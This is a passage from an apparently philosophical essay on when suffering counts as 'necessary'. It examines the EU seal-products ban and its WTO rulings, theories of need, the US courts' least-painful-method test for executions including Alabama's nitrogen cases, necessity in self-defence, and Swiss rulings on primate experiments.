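Canada and Norway challenged the EU's ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO). WTO members promise not to discriminate against each other's goods, but they may restrict trade where this is "necessary to protect public morals". Here "necessary" describes the trade ban, not the seals' suffering. Members also may not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries.

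A WTO panel ruled in November 2013, and the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, ruled in May 2014. Both accepted that concern for seal welfare was a matter of public morals in the EU and that the ban helped to protect those morals. Canada and Norway had suggested admitting products from sealers who could certify that they killed humanely. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this wasn't a realistic alternative because the hunts would be so hard to monitor.

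Canada had also argued that Europeans accept similar risks of suffering in slaughterhouses and in the hunting of other wild animals. The Appellate Body replied that a member may set different levels of protection even when its moral concerns are similar. That is a sensible answer from a trade tribunal, whose role isn't to make Europeans consistent. But because the WTO will accept both protecting seals and neglecting pigs as expressions of a society's morality, we can't use "public morals" to determine which suffering is necessary.

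The Appellate Body was more critical of the indigenous exception. It pointed out that Inuit hunts can cause the same suffering that troubled the European public, and held that the EU hadn't shown how favouring those hunts was related to that concern. It also found the wording too vague. Communities had to hunt for "subsistence" and use at least part of the catch, but products of hunts that were really commercial might still have qualified. Finally, the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit use the exception than to help Greenlanders.

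Bricmont (2024), a Green member of the European Parliament, described the decision in *Regulatory fitness check of Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* as a landmark that upheld the EU's right to ban commercial seal products on moral grounds. Bricmont was right about the ban. The EU lost on the exception, but not because subsistence is a bad reason for causing suffering. The panel had thought that the interests of the Inuit could in principle justify treating their hunts differently. The Appellate Body considered the narrower question of how the exception fitted the aim of protecting seals. A hunter's need gives us no reason to think that the seal suffers less, though it may give us a reason to tolerate the suffering.

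### The amended rule

EU lawmakers amended the Regulation in 2015, abolishing a separate exception for seals killed to manage fish stocks, for which the panel had found no justification. They kept the indigenous exception but made its conditions more explicit. The community must have hunted seals traditionally. The hunt must contribute to its subsistence, which includes food and income, and must not be primarily commercial. The hunters must show due regard for animal welfare, taking into account the community's way of life and the subsistence purpose of the hunt.

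The welfare condition works as a lenient least-harmful-means test. If the goal is to feed a village, the options might include shipping in other food. If the goal is also to preserve a way of life built around hunting, that option is ruled out and some seals have to die. The lawmakers had in effect accepted the second description of the goal.

They didn't extend the same understanding to the Baltic. Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Sweden still permit seal hunting, and according to the European Commission their hunters killed roughly 10,300 seals between 2019 and 2022, mainly to protect fisheries. The hunters can't sell the skins, and Sweden complained that they have to destroy or dump whatever they don't use. Selling the skin of a seal that someone would have shot anyway adds nothing to its suffering. But Finland told the Commission that lifting the ban would encourage more hunting, in which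 case some of the skins would come from seals that would otherwise have lived.

A need test would apply to these hunts one by one. Estonia reported that its hunt supports families on small islands and keeps their traditions alive, which sounds much like the case for the Inuit. Finland reported that seals damage the catch or gear of 350 to 400 fishermen a year, but admitted that shooting seals near fishing gear helps only until new ones arrive, within days or even hours. Humane World for Animals' *REFIT EU Regulation on Trade in Seal Products* (2025) urged the Commission not to restore the fisheries exception and argued that seal-proof gear is the better remedy. If it is, the fishermen have a need, but shooting seals isn't necessary to meet it. The Finnish government said that only some kinds of gear can be made even partly seal-proof without making fishing unprofitable, so part of this dispute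 is about facts.

The Commission's latest assessment, the 2023 report, concluded that the ban seemed effective at keeping other seal products off the market. The Canadian authorities that certify Inuit products complained that too few people in the EU knew about the exception. In May 2024 the Commission began a fuller evaluation, called a fitness check. In October 2026 the research project Seals, Stigma and Survival still described the final report as delayed.

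The public consultation for the fitness check is weak evidence of what Europeans think of subsistence hunting. The European Commission warned in its *Factual Summary Report of the public consultation and call for evidence* that the responses weren't a representative sample. Burke and Kielsen (2025), in *Acknowledging and Addressing the Absence of Greenlandic Input*, calculated that more than two thirds of the questionnaires came from the Netherlands and found none that clearly came from Greenland. Half of the respondents thought the EU had banned seal products completely.

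### Two senses of "need"

In "Claims of Need" (1985), the English philosopher David Wiggins distinguished two senses of "need". In the instrumental sense, we need whatever our purposes require. A sealer who wants to double his catch needs a faster boat, and the sadist in the pasture needs a hot iron. If this were the only sense, the proposal that suffering must serve a need would exclude nothing, because every purpose creates needs of this kind.

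In the other sense, which Wiggins called absolute, a person needs something if going without it will harm them, whatever goals they have chosen. For Wiggins, what a person needs depends on how the world is, and not just on what they think or want. Somebody with scurvy, for example, needs vitamin C even if they have never heard of it.

He made the idea more exact by considering all the futures that are realistic over some period and also morally and socially acceptable. A person needs x absolutely if they will be harmed in every one of those futures in which they go without x. Adding a future to the set can remove needs but not create them, just as adding an option to the option set can lower but not raise the least suffering required. For example, a hunter who would starve this winter without seal meat needs it this winter. If a new harbour could bring in affordable food within ten years,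 he may not need seal meat over that longer period.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked why needs should count for more than desires. In "Necessity and Desire" (1984), he argued that we always need a thing for some end, so a need can't matter more than the end behind it. If I need a dictionary only to finish a crossword, I could give up the crossword, so my need has no more moral weight than my wish to finish it. Frankfurt thought a need deserves priority over a desire when the person will be harmed without the thing and can't escape the harm by choosing to want something else.

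This covers needs that have nothing to do with what we want, such as the need for food. It also covers needs that come from a desire, if the person can't help having it and will suffer real harm when it is frustrated.

Burke and Kielsen interviewed seven professional hunters in South Greenland, and their answers show that one hunt can serve both needs and wishes. Thor Eugenius said that hunters depend on the seal's meat and skin. Another hunter said that "like all other people we need income". Kasper Motzfeldt said that he would have been "very wealthy" if the rules had followed the logic of Greenland and the Inuit. Food is a need in Wiggins's absolute sense, and so is some income in a place where people must buy fuel and clothes, but wealth is not. The death of a single seal can provide food, a modest income and a small part of someone's wealth.

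The word "commercial" doesn't help to separate necessary hunts from unnecessary ones, because it describes how people get their money and not how badly they need it. A Newfoundland sealer with no other work in spring may need the income from his skins more than a prosperous hunter in Greenland does. If need justifies the killing, the EU has drawn the line between permitted and banned seal products in slightly the wrong place.

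### Basic interests before non-basic ones

A seal also has needs in Wiggins's absolute sense, because it will be harmed if it goes without air or if someone shoots it badly. A test based on need therefore has to compare the hunter's interests with the seal's, and two philosophers proposed doing this by ranking those interests.

Donald VanDeVeer divided interests into three levels in "Interspecific Justice" (1979). A being must satisfy its basic interests to survive. It can survive without satisfying its serious interests, but its well-being would suffer considerably. All other interests are peripheral. VanDeVeer favoured a view that also considers psychological capacities. On this view, a human's basic interest can outweigh an animal's basic interest if the animal lacks important capacities that the human has. When the difference in capacities is large enough, even a human's serious interest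 can outweigh an animal's basic interest, but a peripheral one can't.

Under VanDeVeer's principle, avoiding starvation can justify killing a seal, but wanting a fashionable coat can't. A livelihood probably falls between the two, as a serious interest. The principle could therefore permit the Newfoundland hunt, whose products the EU bars from its market, if seals differ enough from people in the relevant capacities and the sealers had no comparable way to earn a living.

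Paul Taylor rejected the appeal to capacities. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that all living things have equal inherent worth and that humans aren't superior to seals or even to trees. He called a human interest basic if rational and informed people would regard it as essential to their existence as persons. In his view, people must give up a non-basic interest when pursuing it expresses contempt for wild creatures, as he thought sport hunting and the luxury trade in wild furs do.

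Even so, Taylor permitted subsistence hunting, such as the killing of seals and whales in the Arctic, where people couldn't grow enough plants to live on. If they refused to kill animals, they would be sacrificing their own lives for them, and Taylor held that creatures of equal worth don't owe each other that. VanDeVeer also permits the starving hunter to kill, but he bases this on the characteristics of humans.

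Taylor's argument depends on people in the Arctic having no alternative to hunting, which is less true than it used to be. Shops in Nunavut, the largely Inuit territory in northern Canada, sell imported food, though the territorial governments told the Commission that it costs more there than anywhere else in the country and that there are few jobs. Imported food is not an alternative for a family that can't afford it. Taylor's argument also applies more easily to eating the meat than to exporting the skins, unless the family needs the money from the skins for ammunition or other necessities.

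Taylor also needed more than two ranks of ends, basic and non-basic. He allowed people to damage wild habitats for some non-basic ends, such as building a museum, if they did as little damage as they could and if informed people who respected nature would still refuse to give up those ends. He had in mind ends that are central to a society's idea of civilised life. But people can only decide whether a museum is that important by judging what museums are worth.

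### Does a need depend on the agent?

Unlike the bare relation between act, end and option set, the need test gives a verdict that agents can't change by redescribing what they want. Under this test, suffering is necessary if it serves some absolute need that nobody could meet with less suffering, whatever the agent had in mind. The burn that saves a bleeding steer is then necessary whoever holds the iron, as it is under Jarvis-Campbell's definition, in this case because the steer itself needs it.

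The sadist's one remaining answer is that he needs to burn steers. In the last section he said it was the only thing he enjoyed. Suppose this is true, he can't change it, and he sinks into a lasting depression if he can't burn them. He then seems to meet Frankfurt's conditions for a need that deserves priority over desires, because frustration harms him and he can't choose to want something else. On the narrowest reading of the test, we would have to let him burn a healthy steer if nothing milder would relieve him.

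We could reply that the steer's basic interest comes first, or that a life of cruelty isn't a good one, so keeping the man from it doesn't harm him in the relevant sense. Both replies are reasonable, but the first ranks the interests of two beings, and the second relies on a view of what it means for a person to flourish. The verdict then depends on someone's account of harm rather than on the man's wishes.

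The same problem arises with culture, where the answer isn't obvious. adelphi's *Support for a fitness check of Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009*, a description of the consultancy's work for the Commission, mentions the "cultural and subsistence needs" of indigenous communities. In *Europe must repeal its unjust seal products ban*, Canadian senators Manning, Busson and Duncan argue that traditional knowledge and skills are disappearing as fewer people hunt. They also cite testimony to a Senate committee that poverty and suicide rose dramatically in northern and Inuit communities after the import bans. Such testimony can't establish that the bans caused the deaths, since much else was changing in those communities. But if losing a way of life does cause despair on that scale, the loss is a harm by almost any standard.

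Wiggins's definition leaves open whether an Inuit community needs the seal hunt. Over fifty years, a government could perhaps move the community into other work without anyone going hungry, and children who never learned to hunt might not miss it. If that future is morally acceptable, the community doesn't need the hunt over that period. If it is unacceptable because it ends a people's way of life, the definition excludes it and the need remains. We have to decide what cultural survival is worth before we can use the definition to determine whether anyone needs it.

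If culture counts towards necessity, it is also hard to limit the exception to the Inuit. Estonian islanders and Newfoundlanders have sealing traditions too, and bullfighting is also a tradition. One could argue that Inuit communities have a special claim because other governments took control of their land and lives, and should not now take away their livelihood as well. I think that is the best argument for the exception, but it is based on justice rather than need, since it would still apply to an Inuit hunter who had become rich.

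### The case for a short list

Defenders of the need test can admit that they need an account of harm and reply that a minimal one is enough. It only has to list the things without which almost any human life goes badly, such as food, health, shelter and some control over one's own life. People who disagree about nearly everything else can accept such a list, and defenders don't have to decide whether poetry is better than football or whether profit is a worthy aim.

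Len Doyal and Ian Gough made an argument of this kind in *A Theory of Human Need* (1991). They identified physical health and personal autonomy as basic needs because people can't take part in any form of social life without them. The argument doesn't assume that any particular life is best, since a priest and a gambler both need to be well enough to pursue their different goals. Doyal and Gough separated these universal needs from the things that satisfy them, which vary between societies. On their account, seal meat can satisfy a basic need in Greenland without being one itself. We can therefore accept an Inuit hunter's claim to food without placing Inuit culture above anyone else's.

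This is a good reply to the charge that needs are just preferences under a grander name. The list also lets us reject many of the purposes that troubled Coleridge and Hawkins without comparing their value. Nobody's health depends on a docked horse or a prize-winning cock, and an extra forty shillings for an ox wouldn't usually keep a farmer from ruin.

The list includes health because a person can't pursue anything without it, but a seal can't pursue anything without being alive. Anyone who relies on the list must still explain why meeting the person's need permits killing the seal, which VanDeVeer and Taylor tried to explain in incompatible ways. They must also explain why nothing outside the list can justify an animal's suffering. A child doesn't need a pet, but few people would call it wrong to give a dog a briefly painful vaccination so that it can live safely with the family, even if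 the dog would have been fine without it.

Defenders could add a rule for minor suffering, or a longer list with more levels. Each addition would bring the verdicts closer to what most people believe, but would also make the list look more like the ranking of ends it was supposed to replace. Or they could keep the list short and accept that much ordinary conduct towards animals is wrong. That rule would be much stricter than the EU's, and it still wouldn't determine how many seals a hungry village may kill.

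## Methods of execution: the least painful means to a fixed end

The tests for dehorning and seal hunting both required someone to judge what a purpose was worth. The least-harmful-means test seems to avoid this, because whoever applies it takes the end as given and looks only for a less harmful way to achieve it. American courts use a version of this test when death row prisoners challenge how a state plans to execute them. The end in these lawsuits is the prisoner's death, so he can't argue that he should live, only that the state should execute him in a different way.

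### How the Supreme Court built the test

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1947 the Supreme Court let Louisiana put Willie Francis in the electric chair a second time after the first attempt failed to kill him. Justice Reed wrote that the Constitution protects a prisoner from cruelty in the method of punishment, but not from "the necessary suffering involved in any method employed to extinguish life humanely".

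In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), two prisoners challenged Kentucky's lethal injection, which used one drug to make a prisoner unconscious, a second to paralyse him and a third to stop his heart. If the first drug didn't work, the other two would cause agony that the paralysed prisoner couldn't show. The prisoners proposed a single large dose of a barbiturate instead, similar to what vets use to put animals down.

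Chief Justice Roberts rejected the challenge in an opinion that two other justices joined. He reasoned that because capital punishment is constitutional, there must be some means of carrying it out, and any means involves some risk of pain. A prisoner therefore had to propose an alternative that was feasible, readily implemented and likely to significantly reduce a substantial risk of severe pain. A state that refused such an alternative without a reason based on the legitimate aims of punishment would violate the Eighth Amendment.

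In the same case, Justice Thomas proposed striking down a method only if the state had deliberately designed it to inflict pain, which makes the verdict depend on the state's goals. Under Roberts's test, a state could violate the Constitution without wanting anyone to suffer, because the verdict depends on the alternatives.

*Glossip v. Gross* (2015) concerned the sedative midazolam, which Oklahoma had adopted because it could no longer obtain the barbiturates it preferred. The prisoners argued that midazolam might not keep them unconscious. They lost 5–4, partly because they hadn't named an alternative that Oklahoma could get. Justice Sotomayor objected that under this rule a state could burn a prisoner at the stake if he failed to name an available alternative. The majority denied this, but a pure least-harmful-means test does have that consequence, because if burning were the only way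 to kill someone, the pain of burning would be necessary for his death.

Russell Bucklew had blood-filled tumours in his head and throat, and feared that Missouri's lethal injection would make them bleed and choke him. He asked to die by nitrogen gas instead. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), the Court ruled against him, again by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Bucklew hadn't shown how Missouri could carry out an execution by nitrogen, or that it would hurt significantly less. He added that Missouri could legitimately refuse to be the first state to try it.

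Judges now apply the test in two parts, which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, set out in *Lee v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2026). A prisoner must first show a substantial risk of "severe pain over and above death itself", and then identify a feasible alternative that would reduce it significantly, not just slightly.

In the notation used earlier, the end E is the prisoner's death. The pain of method a, s(a), is gratuitous to the extent that it exceeds m(E, O), the least pain that any available method of killing him would cause. The law is more lenient than this formula, since a state may cause avoidable pain if the pain isn't severe or if the alternative would reduce it only a little.

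Choosing death alone as the end excludes some purposes. The Supreme Court describes excessive pain as "superadded" to death, a word it took from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who used it for the terror, pain or disgrace that English law added to some executions. Officials disembowelled traitors to terrify other people, and a quick hanging would have done that less well. If the Court had described the end as a terrifying death, some of that pain would have been necessary for it.

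### Nitrogen executions in Alabama

Alabama authorised execution by nitrogen in 2018 and first used it in January 2024. Prison officers strap the prisoner to a gurney, fit an industrial respirator mask to his face and replace the air in it with nitrogen until he dies from lack of oxygen. Sotomayor (2025) recalled in *Boyd v. Hamm* that the state had promised a painless death and unconsciousness within seconds. But Kenneth Smith, the first man to die this way, convulsed for two to four minutes. The state attributed this largely to Smith holding his breath, but witnesses described much the same behaviour at later executions. By October 2025 Alabama had killed six people with nitrogen, and Louisiana one.

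Anthony Boyd, who was next, asked for a firing squad. The trial judge, Emily Marks, assumed that nitrogen would leave him conscious for about two minutes, possibly four. She found that a firing squad would make him unconscious in three to six seconds and that Alabama could readily use one. But she held that a firing squad wouldn't significantly reduce his suffering, because any prisoner feels terror as death approaches and the bullets would add physical pain.

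The Supreme Court refused to stop the execution on 23 October. Sotomayor and two other justices dissented, arguing that nitrogen adds minutes of conscious suffocation to the dread that every method causes. Sotomayor calculated that nitrogen could extend the period of terror up to 140 times.

That figure compares the longest estimate for nitrogen, seven minutes, with the shortest for the firing squad. Comparing two minutes with six seconds gives a ratio of only 20. Both ratios measure how long the suffering lasts, not how bad it is, and Marks distinguished the physical pain of a gunshot from the psychological pain of suffocation. Even so, each second after a gunshot would have to be at least 20 times as bad as a second of suffocation for the two methods to cause equal suffering.

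Alabama executed Boyd that day. Witnesses reported violent thrashing and more than 225 agonised breaths, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Alabama Execution Witnesses Report Violent Thrashing of Prisoner*. The experts in Boyd's case had agreed that people can gasp and jerk while unconscious, so we can't tell from the number of breaths how long he suffered.

In April 2026 Marks held the country's first full trial on nitrogen executions, in a case brought by Jeffery Lee, who had murdered two people during a pawnshop robbery in 1998. She found that nitrogen would probably cause him one to three minutes of severe air hunger, the desperate feeling of needing to breathe, which some patients compare to drowning. In her opinion of 28 May, which opens the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Appendix to Emergency Application* (2026), she quoted Justice Reed's phrase about necessary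 suffering and concluded that Lee hadn't shown anything worse than that.

Eleven days later the Eleventh Circuit reversed her ruling. The appeals judges accepted all her factual findings but considered one to three minutes of such suffering intolerable. Marks had attributed the distress mainly to Lee's survival instincts and his knowledge that he was about to die, so she treated it as part of dying, while the appeals judges treated it as an addition to death. A comparison with the firing squad supports the appeals judges, because a man facing one also knows that he is about to die but doesn't spend minutes trying to breathe.

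Courts disagree partly about facts. In 2025 another appeals court had let Louisiana use nitrogen, relying on expert testimony in the trial court that it was painless and that a firing squad would hurt more. But Marks and the Eleventh Circuit disagreed about the same minutes of suffering, though the goal, execution, was the same for both.

When the case returned to her, Marks found that a firing squad would be feasible and significantly less harmful (CBS News, *Alabama's nitrogen gas executions constitute cruel and unusual punishment, judge rules*). She wrote that the state had "failed to articulate a legitimate penological reason" for refusing it (Quinlan, 2026, *Judge Says Ala. Can't Use Nitrogen To Execute Man*). She therefore barred Alabama from using its nitrogen procedure on Lee. On 11 June the Supreme Court voted 6–3, without giving reasons, not to lift her order (Los Angeles Times,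 2026, *Supreme Court nixes Alabama request for nitrogen execution*). Robin Maher of the Death Penalty Information Center told Law360 that no federal court had previously declared a method unconstitutional under the *Glossip* standard (*Ala. Ruling Leaves Executions In Uncharted Waters*).

The day after Lee's victory, the state's lawyers wrote that the courts had barred Alabama "only from executing him by nitrogen hypoxia", as Alabama Public Radio's *Alabama death row inmate may face lethal injection* (2026) reports. On 17 September the state killed him by lethal injection, according to Law360's *Ala. Executes Prisoner Who Challenged State's Methods* (2026). Lee had once challenged lethal injection too, but he and the state agreed that the challenge was moot when he chose nitrogen in 2018.

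The courts had ruled out one method without requiring Alabama to use the least painful of the rest. They had compared nitrogen with a firing squad, but Lee died by neither method. His jury had voted seven to five for life imprisonment before a judge overruled it, but that vote didn't affect the comparison because it concerned whether the state should kill him at all.

### Why the simplest rule fails

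Philosophers have studied the least-harmful-means test most closely in cases of self-defence. Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012) begins with the usual rule that harm to an attacker is necessary if the defender can't avert an unjustified threat by harming the attacker less. For example, if breaking the attacker's leg would stop her, the defender may not kill her.

Lazar first extends the requirement to avoid unnecessary harm to cover bystanders, and gives harm to them more weight than harm to the attacker because they have nothing to do with the threat. He then considers a defender who shoots his attacker without knowing that a hidden button under his own desk would have raised a barrier between them. The shooting was unnecessary given all the facts, but Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. Otherwise lethal defence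 would almost never be necessary, because a perfectly aimed shot could nearly always disable an attacker without killing her.

These changes don't solve the biggest problem, which is that methods differ in how likely they are to work. Suppose shooting the attacker dead has a 0.9 chance of saving the defender's life, while disarming her has a 0.5 chance and would only break her rib. Both methods can work, so the usual rule requires the defender to disarm her. It would require the same even if disarming her had a 0.1 chance of success, which would give almost no weight to the defender's life.

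Letting the defender choose whatever gives him the best chance, as long as the harm is proportionate to the threat, seems to give the attacker's life far too little weight. If disarming her had a 0.85 chance of success, he could kill her instead to raise that chance by 0.05. Lazar argues that treating "similar" chances as equal wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to decide how similar they must be, and the same objection would arise at the new boundary.

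The options may also differ in how much the defender suffers. He might be certain to survive either way but break his own arm if he disarms the attacker. Lazar concludes that we have to compare the options in pairs. A more harmful option is necessary only if, compared with each less harmful option, the extra protection it gives justifies its extra harm.

McMahan reaches a similar conclusion in *Proportionate Defense*. He first states a simple version of the necessity condition, under which a defensive act is unnecessary if another would be at least as likely to succeed and would do less harm. He then says this isn't strictly correct, because an act can also be unnecessary when the alternative is slightly less likely to succeed but would do much less harm to bystanders.

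### How the value of the end selects the means

A small example shows how the trade works. Option A inflicts 10 units of harm and succeeds with probability 0.90. Option B inflicts 6 units and succeeds with probability 0.85. If the defence fails, the victims lose V, measured in the same units. The expected total cost of each option is the harm it inflicts plus V multiplied by its chance of failure:

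- A costs 10 + 0.10V.
- B costs 6 + 0.15V.

A has the lower total loss only if 4 < 0.05V, that is, if V exceeds 80. Doing nothing inflicts no harm but is certain to fail, so its total loss is V.

| Cost of failure (V) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for doing nothing | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.5 | 6.75 | 5 | Doing nothing |
| 40 | 14 | 12 | 40 | B |
| 80 | 18 | 18 | 80 | A and B tie |
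| 200 | 30 | 36 | 200 | A |

The harm and the chances of success are the same in every row. Only V, the loss from failure, changes, and it determines whether A's extra harm is necessary. A's extra 4 units of harm are justified when V is 200, because they prevent an expected loss of 10, but unnecessary when V is 40, because they prevent an expected loss of only 2. Below a V of about 7, even B does more harm than it prevents.

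The simpler rules go wrong because they give V too small a role. Someone who must use the least harmful method with any chance of success has to choose B even if failure would kill thousands. Someone who may maximise his chances of success, as long as the harm is proportionate, can choose A once V exceeds about 11. If V is 12, choosing A inflicts 4 extra units of harm to prevent an expected loss of 0.6.

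The threshold of 80 also depends on how we weigh the parties' interests. It falls to 40 if harm to a guilty attacker counts half as much, or if harm counts fully but B causes the defender 2 units of trouble that A doesn't. So we need to know how much the end is worth, how much each person's suffering counts and how much inconvenience the agent should accept.

If the agent may set V himself, his goals again determine what is necessary. In the pasture example, a thief can cut out an ear tag but not a brand, so a branded steer is more likely to stay identifiable. The rancher could make the burn necessary just by caring enough about his cattle. If somebody else sets V, they have to judge how much it matters that a rancher can recover a stolen steer.

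On Lazar's account, the weight of each harm depends on whether the threat is unjustified and whether there are grounds to prefer the defender's interests, not on what the agent decides. Suppose a robber can escape a lawful arrest only by breaking a police officer's arm. The injury is necessary for his escape in the ordinary sense, but avoiding a lawful arrest counts for little or nothing, so under Lazar's test he would almost certainly have to surrender. (McMahan and Thomas Hurka argue similarly about soldiers with unjust aims.) Nobody can apply this version of necessity without first deciding whether the end is justified.

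Lazar also shows that necessity normally includes proportionality, because one of the options is usually to do no harm, and comparing a harmful act with that option means asking whether the end is worth the harm. In an execution, doing no harm would mean letting the prisoner live. The Supreme Court keeps proportionality out of these cases by leaving that option out of the comparison. If a prisoner could name life imprisonment as his feasible alternative, a court would have to decide what the state gains by killing him.

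### What needs no ranking of ends

Part of the test can be applied without assigning a value to V. Suppose one method causes less suffering than another, is at least as likely to succeed and burdens the agent no more. The first method then has a lower expected total whatever the end is worth, and however much weight we give to suffering, as long as we give it some. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty could therefore agree, without changing their views on execution itself, that a state shouldn't use the more painful of two equally reliable and equally convenient methods.

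Officials can break this rule without malice, through habit or carelessness, while believing that their method is humane. A Victorian farmer might have done the same by sawing off horns when potash was just as effective and no more trouble.

But the verdict still depends on which end we choose, even though it doesn't depend on how much that end is worth. This is why the sadist in the pasture passes the test. The alternative also has to be at least as good in every relevant respect, and such alternatives are rare. If the agent can point to any advantage of the harsher method, however small, the rule no longer excludes it.

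In *Eating meat*, McMahan (2019) defends a stronger requirement for all acts that cause harm. He says we must choose the least harmful means even when it is "somewhat more burdensome" than a more harmful one. In his example, a soldier in a just war can stop an enemy by causing either a minor injury or a disabling and very painful one. The soldier must choose the minor injury, even though a disabled prisoner would be easier to manage.

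Few people would disagree about the soldier, but "somewhat" implies a limit, and finding it requires deciding how much of the prisoner's pain the guards' convenience can justify. McMahan applies the same necessity requirement to food. He argues that if plants can provide comparable pleasure and nutrition, eating meat from factory farms is wrong because it is unnecessary. But he allows that someone who can't get as much pleasure without meat might satisfy the requirement, and he then relies on proportionality to argue that eating the meat is still wrong.

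### The judgments hidden in the legal test

The Supreme Court's requirement that an alternative be "feasible" is partly factual, because it depends on whether a state can obtain a drug. That may in turn depend on people who oppose executions. According to The Standard's *An overview of capital punishment in the United States*, drug companies refuse to supply prisons with drugs for executions, partly to comply with a European Union ban. If a company's refusal to take part in killing makes a gentler drug unavailable, a more painful death may count as necessary.

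Feasibility also depends on which burdens a state should bear. In *Nance v. Ward* (2022), the Supreme Court let prisoners propose methods that their state's law doesn't authorise, even though the state might then have to change its law. In Lee's case the Eleventh Circuit left Marks to consider the risk that a firing squad would fail, and whether having to find volunteer marksmen among the prison staff was a good reason not to use one.

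The risk of failure brings back the problem of comparing A with B. The Standard reports that lethal injection goes wrong more often than other methods, and on 30 September 2026 two injections failed to kill Christa Pike in Tennessee. A failed execution is bad for the state, which wanted the prisoner dead, but it may also be terrible for the prisoner, who has suffered and may have to go through it again. Someone opposed to the death penalty would count the harm to the prisoner but not the state's failure. Supporters and opponents could therefore disagree about which method was best even if they agreed about how much each one hurt and how often it failed.

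The word "significantly" may partly reflect the difficulty of measuring pain. A small difference between two methods may not be real, and ignoring it for that reason doesn't require a view about the death penalty. The Supreme Court also bases the requirement on deference to a state's choice of procedure, and doesn't want judges to decide which practices are best, so a state may keep a slightly more painful method even when nobody doubts the difference. If the state gained nothing by keeping it, a small reduction in pain would be reason enough to change. How large the reduction has to be depends on how much weight the state's preference deserves.

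Marks reached opposite conclusions about the firing squad in the cases of Boyd and Lee. This doesn't prove that her values changed, because in Lee's case she had held a full trial, where one expert testified that a firing squad causes a quick and painless death, and the appeals court had told her that one to three minutes of air hunger was constitutionally serious. Measurement alone wouldn't have settled either case, because she still had to decide how large a reduction in suffering would oblige Alabama to change its method.

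The phrase "legitimate penological reason" most openly requires a judgment about ends. In *Baze*, Kentucky defended its paralysing drug partly by arguing that it prevented convulsions, which witnesses might mistake for signs of distress. Roberts accepted that the state had an interest in preserving the dignity of the procedure. Justice Stevens pointed out that Kentucky didn't allow vets to use such a drug when putting animals down. A dignified appearance is a separate end from the prisoner's death, and the drug that served it could also hide his agony if the first injection failed.

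In Lee's case the judge found that Alabama hadn't given a legitimate reason for refusing the firing squad. If the state had argued that shooting a man looks barbaric, a judge could have accepted that reason, as Roberts accepted Kentucky's, or rejected it. Either way, the judge would have had to decide how much an execution's appearance matters compared with what the prisoner feels.

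## Experiments on monkeys: weighing suffering against benefit

Swiss officials who review animal experiments must refuse an experiment if the suffering would be disproportionate to the expected gain in knowledge. They therefore have to consider not doing the experiment at all, whereas American judges comparing methods of execution don't consider letting the prisoner live. In October 2009 the Bundesgericht, Switzerland's highest court, relied on this rule to stop two brain research projects on rhesus monkeys in Zurich. According to *Tierversuche* (Sprecher, 2010), these were the first disputed animal experiments that opponents in Switzerland had prevented through the courts.

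In 1889, Mr Justice Hawkins weighed an ox's pain against a farmer's profit in only a few sentences. The Swiss judges explained at length which considerations they weighed on each side and why one side outweighed the other.

### Two experiments in Zurich

Both projects came from an institute run jointly by the city's two universities. In the learning experiment, the researchers wanted to find out how the visual system improves with practice. They planned to operate twice on each of four monkeys under anaesthesia, to fix a head holder to the skull and install a chamber for electrodes. After three to twelve months of training, each monkey would spend about a year in test sessions, usually lasting two and a half to three hours. It would sit in a special chair, unable to move its head, and pull a lever to show whether one line on a screen was to the left or right of another.

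The Bundesgericht's *BGE 135 II 405* (2009) describes a planned experiment in which monkeys would earn a few drops of diluted fruit juice for a correct answer. To make them cooperate, the researchers would stop them from drinking freely on test days, and some hours later give extra fluid to any that hadn't had enough. After one and a half to two years, they would kill the monkeys to see exactly where the electrodes had been. They hoped the results would eventually lead to better rehabilitation for stroke patients.

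The circuits experiment was larger. The Bundesgericht's *Urteil vom 7. Oktober 2009* (2009, BGE 135 II 384) describes a plan to compare the brains of 300 rats, 100 cats and 36 rhesus monkeys. The researchers wanted to know whether the neocortex, a part of the brain that only mammals have, is built from the same basic circuits in every species. They would anaesthetise some animals to remove brain tissue, and others for up to three days to record from their nerve cells, then kill them. They would inject tracers into the brains of the rest, then operate on them again and kill them one to fourteen days later.

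The canton's animal experiments commission, an independent panel of specialists that includes animal protection representatives, advised against both projects. Two of the three outside experts had supported them, and Sprecher reports that the institute had for years received permits for the same methods. According to NZZ's *Affenversuche bleiben verboten* (2009), the commission decided that the aims couldn't justify the experiments, and for the first time it also appealed to the dignity of animals.

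The canton's veterinary office granted the permits anyway. The commission appealed, the health department cancelled the permits for the monkeys, and the researchers then lost in two courts. The commission had challenged only the use of monkeys, so the researchers could still use the rats and cats, and the judges did not have to weigh those animals' suffering.

### How the judges weighed them

Under the Swiss rules at the time, officials had to refuse an experiment if a suitable method without animals could achieve its aim, or if it served none of several approved purposes, such as protecting health or learning about basic life processes. The judges in the circuits case distinguished an indispensable purpose from an indispensable method, which is close to Weir's distinction between unnecessary ends and unnecessary means. But the dispute was about a further condition, that the suffering not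 be disproportionate to the expected knowledge.

The researchers argued that basic research needed no justification beyond the knowledge it produced, so officials shouldn't ask whether doctors would ever use the results. The judges replied that this made sense only if knowledge always outweighed animal suffering, in which case there would be no reason to require a permit. They held that neither freedom of research nor animal protection had priority, and that officials had to weigh the two in each case.

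The judges then ranked protecting human life and health above understanding basic life processes, and an experiment with even a slight bearing on human health above one with none. (Kant, too, had objected to painful experiments done for mere speculation.) The experts thought the learning experiment would produce valuable knowledge, but everyone agreed that its use for stroke patients was extremely uncertain, so the judges rated its overall benefit as relatively low.

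In the circuits case, the researchers hoped for a first comprehensive theory of the neocortex, but admitted they couldn't solve such a large problem in the three years the permit would cover. They wanted officials to consider the long-term goal. The judges refused, because reaching that goal would take countless further experiments, and it would be unfair to compare the results of all those experiments with the suffering caused by one.

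Swiss officials graded suffering from 0 to 3. The health department gave the learning experiment the highest grade, citing the monkeys' thirst, long hours in the chair and fixed heads. Specialists disagreed about whether the chair was bad enough to raise the grade from 2 to 3, and the judges accepted "3, possibly 2". The circuits experiment received a 2.

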